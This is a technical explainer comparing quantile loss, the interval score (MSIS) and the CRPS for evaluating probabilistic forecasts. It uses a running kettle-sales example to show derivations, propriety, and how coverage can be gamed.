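# Scoring probabilistic forecasts: the mean scaled interval score, the continuous ranked probability score and quantile loss compared

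## Probabilistic forecasts and what makes a score fair

A probabilistic forecast gives a range or distribution of possible values for an uncertain quantity, whereas a point forecast gives a single value. Weather services, central banks and epidemiologists routinely publish such probabilistic forecasts. Judging one is awkward because the outcome is only one number. A scoring rule, or score, converts the forecast and the outcome into a single number, which the evaluator averages over many forecasts. Three families of scores are widely used for numerical quantities: the mean scaled interval score (MSIS), the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and quantile losses. All of them are penalties, so lower is better.

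### Distribution functions, quantiles and intervals

Take a shop that has to forecast next month's sales of a kettle. Its forecaster expects about 100 and describes the uncertainty with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. (Kettles sell in whole units and the bell curve does not, but nothing below depends on that.)

The distribution function F gives, for every value y, the probability that sales are y or less. Here F(100) = 0.5 and F(120) is about 0.84. Conversely, the quantile at level τ is the value that sales fall below with probability τ. The shop's 0.9 quantile is about 126 kettles, so a manager who stocks 126 should run out in one month out of ten. Where F jumps, as it does when sales are counted in whole units, the quantile is usually defined as the smallest y with F(y) ≥ τ.

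The central prediction interval at level 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so the interval runs from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile, which for the shop is 61 to 139 kettles.

The word "central" matters because infinitely many intervals hold 95% of the probability, including the one from the 0.01 quantile to the 0.96 quantile, roughly 53 to 135 kettles. In *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) studied the case where forecasters state only the target percentage, not the quantiles. They concluded that ranking such intervals is difficult and perhaps impossible. Naming the two quantiles removes the ambiguity, and the interval scores discussed here all assume this has been done.

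### The formats in which forecasts arrive

The shop's forecaster could report the interval alone, a list of quantiles (say, at levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9), a thousand simulated sales figures, or the full distribution. Current forecasting software produces most of these. Time series foundation models are large models pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts them by what they output. Lag-Llama outputs the parameters of a heavy-tailed bell-shaped curve, Chronos-T5 outputs probabilities for a grid of bins, Chronos-2 and TimesFM output quantiles, and Sundial outputs sampled future paths.

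Converting a more detailed forecast format into a less detailed one is easy. For example, an evaluator can get the 0.9 quantile from a thousand simulated values by sorting them and taking the 900th. Converting the other way requires guesswork. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that a forecast with quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 supports interpolation inside that range, but extrapolating to the 1st or 99th percentile is unreliable. An evaluator who has only those nine quantiles therefore cannot properly score a 95% interval, because its ends lie outside that range.

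Separate forecast distributions for each month also omit the dependence between months. Suppose the shop wants the total for two months, each with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. If the two months are independent, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 145 to 255. If they rise and fall together perfectly, it runs from about 122 to 278. The monthly distributions are identical in both cases. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many joint distributions share the same step-by-step distributions but give different answers to such questions. Among these formats, only sampled paths preserve the dependence. Evaluators normally apply the MSIS, the CRPS and quantile loss one month at a time, which gives forecasters no credit for getting the dependence right.

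### Calibration, sharpness and coverage

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026), it should rain on 70% of the days for which the forecaster said 70%, and likewise for every other percentage. Sales of the kettles should fall below the forecast 0.9 quantile in about nine months out of ten, below the 0.5 quantile in about half, and so on.

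Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. The owner can measure it before the month begins, for instance by the width of the 95% interval, which is 78 kettles. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, an aim that much of the field has since adopted.

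Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. It is a bad target, though it is simple to compute and explain. A forecaster who must reach 95% can announce "anywhere from minus infinity to infinity" in 19 months out of 20, and "between 100 and 100.01" in the remaining month. This achieves 95% coverage but gives the shop no useful information. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a predictor as a baseline. It alternates between infinite and empty sets on a fixed cycle, so its coverage error returns to exactly zero at the end of each cycle.

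The trick can also meet stricter coverage requirements. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that drawing the infinite interval at random with probability 95%, regardless of conditions, gives the right coverage separately for December, for sale weeks and for every other condition the forecaster can observe. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), any method that guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution must be just as uninformative when the conditions vary continuously. A forecaster who also puts the sliver at the median can meet a requirement that misses split evenly, with 2.5% above the interval and 2.5% below.

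Grouping months by the interval itself does reveal the trick, since coverage is then 100% in one group and practically zero in the other. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, call an interval forecast auto-calibrated when its two ends are the correct quantiles given that interval. They add that auto-calibration is generally hard to verify in practice, because doing so requires the distribution of outcomes given each interval.

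Nobody needs to cheat for coverage to mislead. If the shop's intervals cover 99% of outcomes in nine quiet months and 83% in three busy ones, the yearly average is 95%. A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues makes the weakness plain. In each of 10,000 rounds a computer drew a signal μ from a standard normal distribution, then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters competed:

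- The ideal forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored μ and issued the long-run distribution every time, like a shop forecaster who never opens the order book.
- The unfocused forecaster knew μ but blended in a second bell curve, shifted at random one unit up or down.
- Hamill's forecaster picked at random among three faulty forecasts: half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or centred and too wide.

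| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Coverage barely separates the four. Width does, and so does the CRPS, a score of the whole distribution.

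Choosing the narrowest intervals among forecasts with the right coverage can reward a worse forecast. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tested this rule on 100,000 forecasts of a simulated series whose volatility changes from step to step. Intervals taken from the true quantiles covered 95.01% of outcomes and had an average width of 4.00. A rival method, designed to minimize average width at 95% coverage, covered 94.98% with an average width of 3.79, so it wins under the rule. But it saves width by shrinking its intervals to a single point exactly when the outcome is most uncertain. For the shop, that would mean forecasting a single number instead of a range in the least predictable month of the year. Askanazi and colleagues also object that the rule can't usefully rank two forecasts that both fall short of their stated coverage,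 which is common in practice.

Adding a penalty for width to a penalty for misses can also reward a dishonest forecast. Suppose the kettle forecaster receives one penalty point per kettle of width and a flat 40 points for a miss. The honest 95% interval receives 78.4 points for width and an average of 2 for misses, or 80.4 in total. The single number 100 has no width and almost always misses, so it receives about 40. The miss penalty has to be designed so that the honest interval has the lowest expected total.

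### Proper and strictly proper scores

Suppose the forecaster believes the chance that sales pass 90 is 0.7, and has to report a probability p. Let x be 1 if sales pass 90 and 0 if they do not. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and x, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is smallest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. If the penalty is the squared difference, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², which is smallest at p = 0.7, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. The squared penalty is the Brier score, which dates from 1950.

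The general definition has the same shape. Write S(F, y) for the penalty when the forecast is F and the outcome is y, and S(F, G) for the average penalty when outcomes follow the distribution G. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a score proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. One can read G as the truth, in which case the true distribution gets the best expected score, or as the forecaster's belief, in which case reporting that belief is the best policy. The guarantee concerns averages. In a single month a reckless forecast can still win by luck.

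Some scores that look sensible fail this test. One is the linear score, which is the forecast density at the outcome, so higher is better. For the kettles, the honest bell curve earns 0.014 on average, while a forecast concentrated in a narrow range around 100 earns almost 0.020. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a simulated comparison of five forecasters. The best forecaster had the most information and used it correctly. The CRPS and the logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the density at the outcome), both strictly proper, ranked that forecaster first. The linear score favored a forecaster who had the same information but issued the wrong distribution, and the difference was statistically significant.

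A score is strict only with respect to a particular target, such as the whole distribution or a pair of quantiles. Suppose a second forecaster thinks that a hotel will either place a large order or not, so that sales will be near 65 or near 135 with hardly anything in between, but has the same 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles as the first, 61 and 139. A score that uses only the 95% interval gives the two forecasters the same penalty for every possible outcome, so someone who believes in two humps can report one without being penalised for it. Such a score is still proper for distributions, since an honest report always has the best expected score, but it is not strictly proper for them, since other reports can tie with it. It can still be strict for the two quantiles. Allen and colleagues define a strictly consistent score for a central interval as one whose expected value is lowest only when both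 ends are correct quantiles at their levels. Lindgren similarly describes a proper score as "targeting" the median or the mean.

The CRPS is strictly proper for the whole distribution, provided that the distributions have finite means. A quantile loss averaged over nine levels assesses only those nine quantiles, so a forecaster can change the distribution between them without affecting the score. A finer grid leaves less freedom, since specifying every quantile specifies the distribution, as Gneiting and Raftery note. Whether this freedom matters depends on the user. For example, a shop that always stocks up to the 0.9 quantile of its demand forecast needs only that quantile.

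The three families differ in which part of a forecast they measure. The MSIS depends on the two ends of one central interval, which was the 95% interval in the M4 forecasting competition that adopted it. A quantile loss depends on one quantile, or on several when the evaluator averages over levels, and the CRPS depends on the entire distribution function. All are proper, so no forecaster can beat the true distribution in expectation under any of them. But real forecasters do not have the true distribution, and propriety does not determine how imperfect forecasts rank. Suppose one of the shop's forecasters has the median right and the tails too narrow, while a colleague has the tails right and the median ten kettles too high. The first forecaster does better on a loss at the median, and the colleague does better on a score of the 95% interval. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores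 can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) summarises the econometrician Andrew Patton's result on when proper scores are certain to agree. Both forecasts must be correctly specified, free of estimation error, and nested in their information, meaning that one forecaster knows everything the other knows. Few pairs of real forecasts meet those conditions, so the choice of score can decide which method ranks higher.

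## Quantile loss at a single level

Quantile loss scores a forecast q of the quantile at a single level τ. The penalty depends only on τ, q and the outcome y. The other scores in this comparison are combinations of such penalties. The interval score, for example, is a weighted sum of two of them.

### The formula and its two slopes

The loss, which much of the literature calls the pinball loss, is

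ρ_τ(q, y) = τ·max(y − q, 0) + (1 − τ)·max(q − y, 0).

At most one of the two terms is above zero. The loss is τ per unit when the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1 − τ per unit when it falls short. At level 0.9, each kettle sold above the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and each kettle below it adds 0.1. Levels below 0.5 penalize high forecasts more than low ones. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) gives the example of τ = 0.2, where the loss is 0.2 per unit for guessing too low and 0.8 for guessing too high.

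Here are the losses for two forecasts of the shop's monthly sales under three possible outcomes:

| Forecast q | Outcome y | Loss at τ = 0.5 | Loss at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 140 | 20 | 36 |
| 126 | 80 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 126 | 100 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 126 | 140 | 7 | 12.6 |

At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error. At τ = 0.9 the forecast of 126 has a slightly higher loss than the forecast of 100 in the two ordinary months and a much lower one in the busy month.

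The loss grows in proportion to the miss, so a miss of 100 kettles produces ten times the loss of a miss of ten. Under squared error, it would produce a hundred times the loss. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason forecasts fitted with quantile loss are generally less sensitive to a few extreme observations.

Some authors multiply the whole formula by 2. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) do so in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, which makes the loss at the median equal to the absolute error. The formula here has no factor of 2. Including the factor doubles every score but doesn't change the ranking at any level. Bracher and colleagues point out that the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition used a score half the size of theirs. Gneiting and Raftery flip the sign, so that higher is better. Many papers write α for the level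 of a quantile, but elsewhere in this comparison α is the miss rate of an interval.

### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Suppose the forecaster raises q by a tiny amount. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above q, so the gap shrinks and the loss falls by τ per unit. With probability F(q) the outcome lies below, and the loss rises by 1 − τ per unit. On balance the expected loss changes at the rate

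(1 − τ)·F(q) − τ·(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ,

as *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) also shows in one line. While F(q) is below τ the rate is negative and the forecaster gains by going higher. Once F(q) is above τ, going higher hurts. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F(q) = τ, at the τ quantile.

For the shop at level 0.9, F is 0.69 at a forecast of 110, so raising the forecast by one kettle lowers the expected loss by about 0.21. At 140, F is 0.977, and raising the forecast by one kettle increases the expected loss by about 0.08. Moving a forecast further from the true quantile on the same side never lowers the expected loss. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls this property order sensitivity.

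The argument also holds when F has jumps or flat stretches. If F jumps from 0.88 to 0.91 at 126 kettles, the rate changes from −0.02 to +0.01 there, so 126 is the minimum. Flat stretches produce ties. If sales will be either 65 or 135, with equal probability, every value from 65 to 135 is a median and has an expected loss of 17.5. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, prove that the set of values with the lowest expected loss is always exactly the set of τ quantiles.

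In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Gneiting traces this result to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Ferguson in 1967, and adds the condition that the distribution has a finite mean. The result is also the basis of quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978. In quantile regression, the modeller picks the parameters with the lowest average quantile loss on past data, and can then use the same loss function to score the model's forecasts.

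The guarantee helps only forecasters who know which quantile the evaluator wants. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value averages about 1. One forecaster knew the process and reported the correct mean for each day, while a "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. Under absolute error, which is twice the quantile loss at τ = 0.5, the pessimist scored 0.96 and the informed forecaster scored 0.97, where lower is better. The informed forecaster lost because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the asset's distribution was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median scored 0.86.

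### What an error costs

Adding up the rate F(x) − τ on the way from the true quantile q* to the reported value q gives the full price of a wrong forecast:

expected loss at q − expected loss at q* = ∫ from q* to q of (F(x) − τ) dx.

If q lies below q*, the integrand is negative but the integral runs from q* down to q, so the result is still positive. Steinwart and Christmann prove a version that also covers jumps and ties.

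Close to q*, the distribution function is nearly a straight line whose slope is the density f(q*). The area under that line is a triangle, so

extra loss ≈ ½·f(q*)·(q − q*)².

Chen and Li (2025), in *Colorful Pinball*, derive the same approximation. Quantile loss is linear in the distance between q and the outcome, but the extra expected loss from misplacing q is roughly quadratic near the true quantile. This is because a small shift in q lowers the loss for some outcomes and raises it for others, and near the true quantile the two effects almost cancel. A median forecast that is off by one kettle adds about 0.01 to the expected loss.

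The density in the formula matters a great deal for the tails. Here is what a ten-kettle error costs the shop's forecaster, computed exactly from the normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20:

| Level τ | True quantile | Lowest expected loss | Extra loss if ten too low | Extra loss if ten too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 7.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 125.6 | 3.51 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
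| 0.975 | 139.2 | 1.17 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The approximation gives 1.00, 0.44 and 0.15. At the upper levels, reporting a quantile too low adds more to the true expected loss than reporting it too high by the same amount, because the density rises towards the centre and falls beyond the quantile. So a forecaster who is unsure of the 0.975 quantile does better to err on the high side.

The same ten-kettle error adds about a seventh as much loss at level 0.975 as at the median, but errors tend to be larger at 0.975. When a forecaster estimates a quantile by sorting M past outcomes, the standard error is roughly √(τ(1 − τ)/M) divided by the density at the quantile, a formula that *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) uses. With 100 past months from the shop's distribution, the standard error is 2.5 kettles at the median, 3.4 at level 0.9 and 5.3 at level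 0.975. For errors of these sizes, the approximation gives an average extra loss of 0.063, 0.051 and 0.042, so the estimate at 0.975 adds less loss than the estimate of the median even though it is typically twice as far off.

The same difficulty arises when an evaluator infers errors from losses. An extra loss of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 3 kettles at the median and about 8 at level 0.975. Steinwart and Christmann prove that a small extra loss implies a forecast close to the true quantile, but their bound is looser when there is less probability near that quantile. With real forecasts, the evaluator knows neither q* nor the lowest possible loss. But the lowest loss is the same for everyone forecasting the same outcomes, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's average loss from another's.

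When each case has many outcomes, training on their sample quantile instead of the individual outcomes can bias the model. Suppose a chain has 100 comparable shops, and a modeller computes the sample 0.9 quantile of their sales figures and trains on that, still with the loss at level 0.9. The model then learns the 0.9 quantile of the *estimates*, which would be about 4.4 kettles too high by the formula in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*. Quantiles below the median come out too low for the same reason, and at the median this bias vanishes.

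Quantile loss and coverage also weight the same error differently. Suppose sales have a standard deviation of 10 kettles in a quiet month and 40 in a busy one, and the forecaster sets the 0.9 quantile two kettles too low in both. The chance that sales fall below the forecast drops to 86.0% in the quiet month but only to 89.1% in the busy one. The squared coverage error is nearly twenty times as large in the quiet month, while the extra quantile loss is only about four times as large. Chen and Li show that, to a first approximation, the squared coverage error depends on the square of the density, while the extra loss depends on the density.

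They propose multiplying the loss by an estimate of the density when the goal is coverage that holds case by case. On eight datasets, a version that limited extreme weights had a lower average squared coverage error, measured within groups of similar cases, than the same procedure with plain quantile loss, though the margin was small on some of them. A shop that cares about how many kettles it is short, rather than about coverage, has no reason to weight the loss this way, because being two kettles short costs it the same in any month.

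### Ordering stock

The level τ can come straight from a shop's accounts. Suppose the shop has to order kettles before the month begins. It forgoes £18 of profit for every customer it turns away and loses £2 on every kettle left over. If it orders q and customers want y, the cost in pounds is

18·max(y − q, 0) + 2·max(q − y, 0) = 20·ρ_0.9(q, y).

So the shop's bill is 20 times the quantile loss at level 0.9. In general, if each unit short costs c_u and each unit left over costs c_o, the matching level is τ = c_u/(c_u + c_o). Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) also relates the level to the costs of guessing too low and too high, which may differ.

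With these prices the shop should order 126 kettles, at an expected cost of about £70. An owner who orders the expected 100 faces about £160. If the two costs were equal, 100 would be the right order. And if leftovers cost £18 and lost sales £2, it would be 74. (The y here is what customers want to buy. A shop that sells out sees only its sales, which understate demand in exactly the months that matter most for a high quantile.)

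A retailer with many products has many cost ratios and so needs many levels. In *Distribution-Free Multi-Horizon Forecasting and Vending System*, Quenneville-Bélair, Wolff and colleagues describe a system at Amazon that forecasts demand for each product at a fixed set of quantiles and lets users request any other. It interpolates linearly between the fixed levels and assumes exponential tails beyond them.

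One can also see the order as a series of bets, one per kettle. Ordering a 120th kettle is a bet that customers will want at least 120. It wins £18 if they do and loses £2 if they don't. Ehm and colleagues analyse bets of this form and show that, with these payoffs, one should bet exactly when the 0.9 quantile exceeds the threshold. Quantile loss adds up the regret over all thresholds, weighting each equally.

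An evaluator could weight the thresholds unequally rather than equally, for example because storage and profit per kettle both double beyond 120, and the true 0.9 quantile would still have the lowest expected loss. The general form replaces q and y in the formula with g(q) and g(y), where g is any increasing function. If g is the logarithm, the loss depends on the ratio of forecast to outcome. In 2004 Gneiting and Raftery wrote that they did not know whether this family contained every proper score for a quantile. In 2009 Gneiting credited Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) with showing that it does under mild conditions.

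Like proper scores in general, members of the family can rank two flawed forecasts differently, for example when one forecaster errs mostly in small months and the other mostly in large ones. Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average score at each threshold. A forecaster whose curve is lower everywhere scores better under every member of the family, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. The plain version is practical because its result is in kettles, and it is the right one for a shop whose costs per kettle are constant.

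### What one level leaves out

Two forecasters with the same 0.9 quantile always get the same loss at that level, just as two with the same 95% interval get the same score for that interval. Suppose a rival forecasts the shop's sales with a normal distribution with mean 119.2 and standard deviation 5. Its 0.9 quantile is 125.6, the same as the original forecaster's, but the original forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of selling fewer than 105 kettles, and the rival puts that chance at 0.2%. A forecaster could also place the top 10% of the probability at 130 kettles or at 10,000 and get the same loss.

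Real models differ in which quantile levels they forecast well. In *Quantile Combination for the EEM20 Wind Power Forecasting Competition*, Browell, Gilbert and colleagues forecast wind power in four Swedish regions with two kinds of model, one built from decision trees and one from smooth curves. The tree model had lower quantile loss than the smooth model in the middle of the distribution but higher loss towards the tails. An evaluator who looked only at the median would have picked the tree model. Browell and colleagues combined the two with a separate weight at each level, which beat both models in all four regions and took second place in the competition.

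Checking several levels separately is therefore informative, but the raw numbers are not comparable from one level to the next. For a correct forecast, the expected loss at level τ works out as

τ(1 − τ) × (average outcome above the quantile − average outcome below it).

For the shop at level 0.9, sales average 135.1 in the months above the quantile and 96.1 in the months below. Multiplying the difference of 39.0 by τ(1 − τ) = 0.09 gives an expected loss of 3.51. The expected loss falls as the level rises from the median to 0.975, because τ(1 − τ) drops from 0.25 to 0.024 and the gap between the two averages widens too slowly to offset this.

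For a correct standard normal forecast, the formula reduces to the height of the bell curve at the quantile, which is 0.399 at the median, 0.175 at level 0.9 and 0.058 at level 0.975. (With the factor of 2, these become 0.798, 0.351 and 0.117.) Even a perfect forecaster has almost seven times as much loss at the median as at 0.975, so the smaller loss at 0.975 is not evidence of skill in the tails.

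It is fairer to compare each loss with the lowest achievable loss at the same level. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the ratio of the extra loss to the lowest loss is approximately ½·((q − q*)/σ)², because both are roughly proportional to the height of the bell curve at q*. A ten-kettle error therefore raises the shop's loss by about an eighth at any level. However, the error adds only 0.11 or 0.20 to the raw loss at 0.975, compared with 0.98 at the median, so the median error would dominate a plain sum of losses over several levels.

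## The interval score

The interval score is the width of a central prediction interval plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. Many authors call it the Winkler score, after a 1972 paper by Winkler, though Gneiting and Raftery trace it to Dunsmore in 1968. The mean scaled interval score (MSIS) is the average interval score divided by the typical error of a naive forecast.

For an interval from L to U that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the score is

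(U − L) + (2/α)·max(L − y, 0) + (2/α)·max(y − U, 0).

The width of the interval always adds to the score, and one of the two penalties is added only when the outcome falls outside the interval. The factor 2/α is 4 for a 50% interval, 20 for a 90% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. At the 95% level, missing by one kettle therefore adds as much to the score as 40 kettles of width.

Suppose the shop sells 138 kettles in a month for which three forecasters had issued 95% intervals:

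| Interval | Width | Missed by | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 to 139 | 78 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| 65 to 135 | 70 | 3 | 120 | 190 |
| 80 to 120 | 40 | 18 | 720 | 760 |

Had the shop sold 110 kettles, all three intervals would have covered the outcome, and the scores would have been 78, 70 and 40. The order reverses because an interval that covers the outcome is scored only on its width. The third forecaster scores 38 points lower than the first in every such month, but the one bad miss cancels out 18 months of that advantage.

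### Deriving it from two quantile losses

The quantile losses of the two ends, at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, are

ρ_{α/2}(L, y) = (α/2)·max(y − L, 0) + (1 − α/2)·max(L − y, 0)

ρ_{1−α/2}(U, y) = (1 − α/2)·max(y − U, 0) + (α/2)·max(U − y, 0).

If the outcome lies inside the interval, it is above L and below U, so the two losses add up to

(α/2)·(y − L) + (α/2)·(U − y) = (α/2)·(U − L).

The outcome cancels, and multiplying by 2/α leaves the width.

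If the outcome lies above U, the sum is

(α/2)·(y − L) + (1 − α/2)·(y − U).

Splitting y − L into (U − L) + (y − U) turns this into

(α/2)·(U − L) + (y − U),

and multiplying by 2/α gives (U − L) + (2/α)·(y − U), which is the width plus the penalty. The case below L works the same way with the two ends swapped. The interval score is therefore 2/α times the sum of the two quantile losses, whatever the outcome.

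The second row of the table confirms this. With L = 65, U = 135 and sales of 138, the loss at level 0.025 is 0.025 × 73 = 1.825 and the loss at level 0.975 is 0.975 × 3 = 2.925. They add up to 4.75, and 40 times that is 190.

Each quantile loss has its lowest expected value at the correct quantile, so their sum has its lowest expected value when both ends of the interval are correct. Allen and colleagues use this argument to show that the interval score is consistent for central intervals. Since L appears in only one of the losses and U only in the other, a forecaster can choose each end separately.

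Some older work uses a different scale. In their 2004 report, Gneiting and Raftery set the penalty at 2α per unit of width and 4 per unit of miss, which is the score above multiplied by 2α. Rankings at any one level stay the same, but scores for 95% intervals are ten times smaller.

### When a wider interval pays

Suppose the forecaster considers raising U by one kettle. The extra width costs one point for certain. It saves 40 points in every month when sales exceed the old bound by at least a kettle. Treating sales as continuous, the expected score changes at the rate

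1 − 40 × (chance that sales exceed U)

per kettle, so moving the bound out pays only while that chance is above 1/40, or 2.5%. For other levels the threshold is α/2.

With the shop's normal distribution (mean 100, standard deviation 20), sales exceed 130 in 6.7% of months. Raising U by one kettle from 130 therefore adds 1 point for width but cuts the expected penalty by about 2.7 points. Sales exceed 150 in only 0.6% of months, so raising U by one kettle there still adds 1 point but cuts the expected penalty by only about 0.25. The two effects are equal at 139, the 0.975 quantile. The same rule sets L, using the chance that sales fall below it.

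The interval score rewards honest intervals because its penalty is proportional to the size of the miss. Under the flat penalty of 40 points per miss considered earlier, the shop's forecaster did best by reporting the single number 100, a failure that Askanazi and colleagues call the Casella paradox. Under the interval score, that forecast has no width but misses by 16 kettles on average, so its expected score is 638, compared with 93.5 for the honest interval.

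When the chance of an outcome beyond a bound is exactly α/2, moving the bound does not change the expected score, so quite different intervals can tie when the data are counts. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, give an example with 80% intervals, where the penalty factor is 10. A product might sell 0, 1, 2 or 3 units a month with probabilities 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The interval from 1 to 2 has width 1 and an expected penalty of 2. The interval from 0 to 3 has width 3 and no penalty. Both have an expected score of 3, as do the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, and all four are correct central intervals by the usual definition of a quantile.

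An evaluator who prefers the shortest of the four intervals, or the one with the highest coverage, cannot use the score to encourage forecasters to report it. Coverage checks can also fail in this example, because a perfect forecaster's 80% intervals might cover 90% or even 100% of outcomes, and a test for exactly 80% would reject them. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that comparing forecasters by a consistent score remains valid for such data.

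### The expected score of a correct forecast

For a standard normal outcome Z, the correct 95% interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96, so its width is 3.92. The penalty depends on how far Z lands beyond the upper bound z = 1.96 on average, counting zero when it does not. Writing φ for the height of the standard normal curve, this average is

∫ from z to ∞ of (x − z)·φ(x) dx = φ(z) − z·(α/2) = 0.0584 − 0.0490 = 0.0094.

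(The integral of x·φ(x) from z upward is φ(z), and the probability above z is α/2.) The lower end contributes the same amount, so the expected penalty is 2 × 40 × 0.0094 ≈ 0.76, and the expected score is 3.92 + 0.76 = 4.68.

In general the width is 2z and the expected penalty is (4/α)·φ(z) − 2z, so the total is (4/α)·φ(z). This agrees with the expected quantile loss of 0.0584 at level 0.975 found earlier, since two such losses times 40 make 4.68. For a 90% interval the formula gives 4.13. In a simulation of 1,000 rounds by Allen and colleagues, an ideal forecaster with standard normal errors averaged 4.23. Its intervals happened to cover 88% of outcomes instead of 90%, which accounts for a slightly higher penalty.

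A normal distribution with another standard deviation multiplies everything by it. For the shop, the correct interval has a width of 78.4 and an expected penalty of 15.1. Width thus makes up 84% of the total, although in the 5% of months with a miss the penalty averages about 300 points. Here is how the expected score changes if the forecaster has the centre right and the width wrong:

| 95% interval issued | Actual coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
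|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too narrow | 88.3% | 62.7 | 40.1 | 102.8 |
| Correct | 95.0% | 78.4 | 15.1 | 93.5 |
| 20% too wide | 98.1% | 94.1 | 5.0 | 99.1 |

An interval that is too narrow scores worse than one that is too wide by the same amount, for the reason given earlier for single quantiles.

### Size of misses and number of misses

Coverage depends only on how many observations fall outside the interval, while the interval score also depends on how far outside they fall, so the two can favor different forecasters. *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables* (Gneiting, 2004) compared two methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm site on the Oregon–Washington border. One was a standard time series model that extrapolated from recent values. The other, which Gneiting had developed with colleagues, also used measurements from nearby stations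 and switched between weather regimes. Both methods produced 90% intervals from May to November 2003.

In July the standard model's intervals covered 89.2% of outcomes and averaged 6.21 metres per second in width. The regime-switching intervals covered only 86.7% but were narrower, averaging 5.14 metres per second. The regime-switching method had the lower, and therefore better, interval score, 7.05 compared with 8.85 on the scale used here, although an evaluator who looked only at coverage would have picked the standard model.

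Narrower intervals explain only part of that gap. Subtracting the widths from the scores leaves average penalties of 1.9 for the regime-switching method and 2.6 for the standard model. The regime-switching method missed more often but had a lower average penalty because its misses were smaller. Dividing the penalties by the factor of 20 and by the share of misses gives an average miss of about 0.7 metres per second for the regime-switching method and 1.2 for the standard model. The regime-switching method had the lower score in all seven months and the lower coverage in six of them.

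The interval score also ranks the true quantiles ahead of the rival method from Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, whose intervals shrank to a point when the outcome was most uncertain. On their smaller scale, the rival's average score was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for intervals made of the true quantiles. A third method, which issued the same interval at every step, also covered 95% of outcomes and scored 0.79.

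### What does not affect the score

The interval score is the same wherever the outcome falls inside the interval. Bracher and colleagues plot the score against the outcome, and the curve is flat between the two bounds and rises with slope 2/α as the outcome moves beyond either one. For the interval from 61 to 139, the shop's forecaster gets 78 points whether the shop sells 62 kettles or 100. To assess the forecaster's central estimate, one has to score the median separately.

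According to Askanazi and colleagues, the economist Richard Schmalensee proposed a variant in 1976 that adds a penalty of 2/α per unit of distance between the outcome and the interval's midpoint. This penalty doesn't distort forecasts for symmetric distributions, because the midpoint of the correct central interval is the median. For skewed distributions, the midpoint differs from the median, so the forecaster can reduce the added penalty by shifting both ends of the interval away from their correct quantiles.

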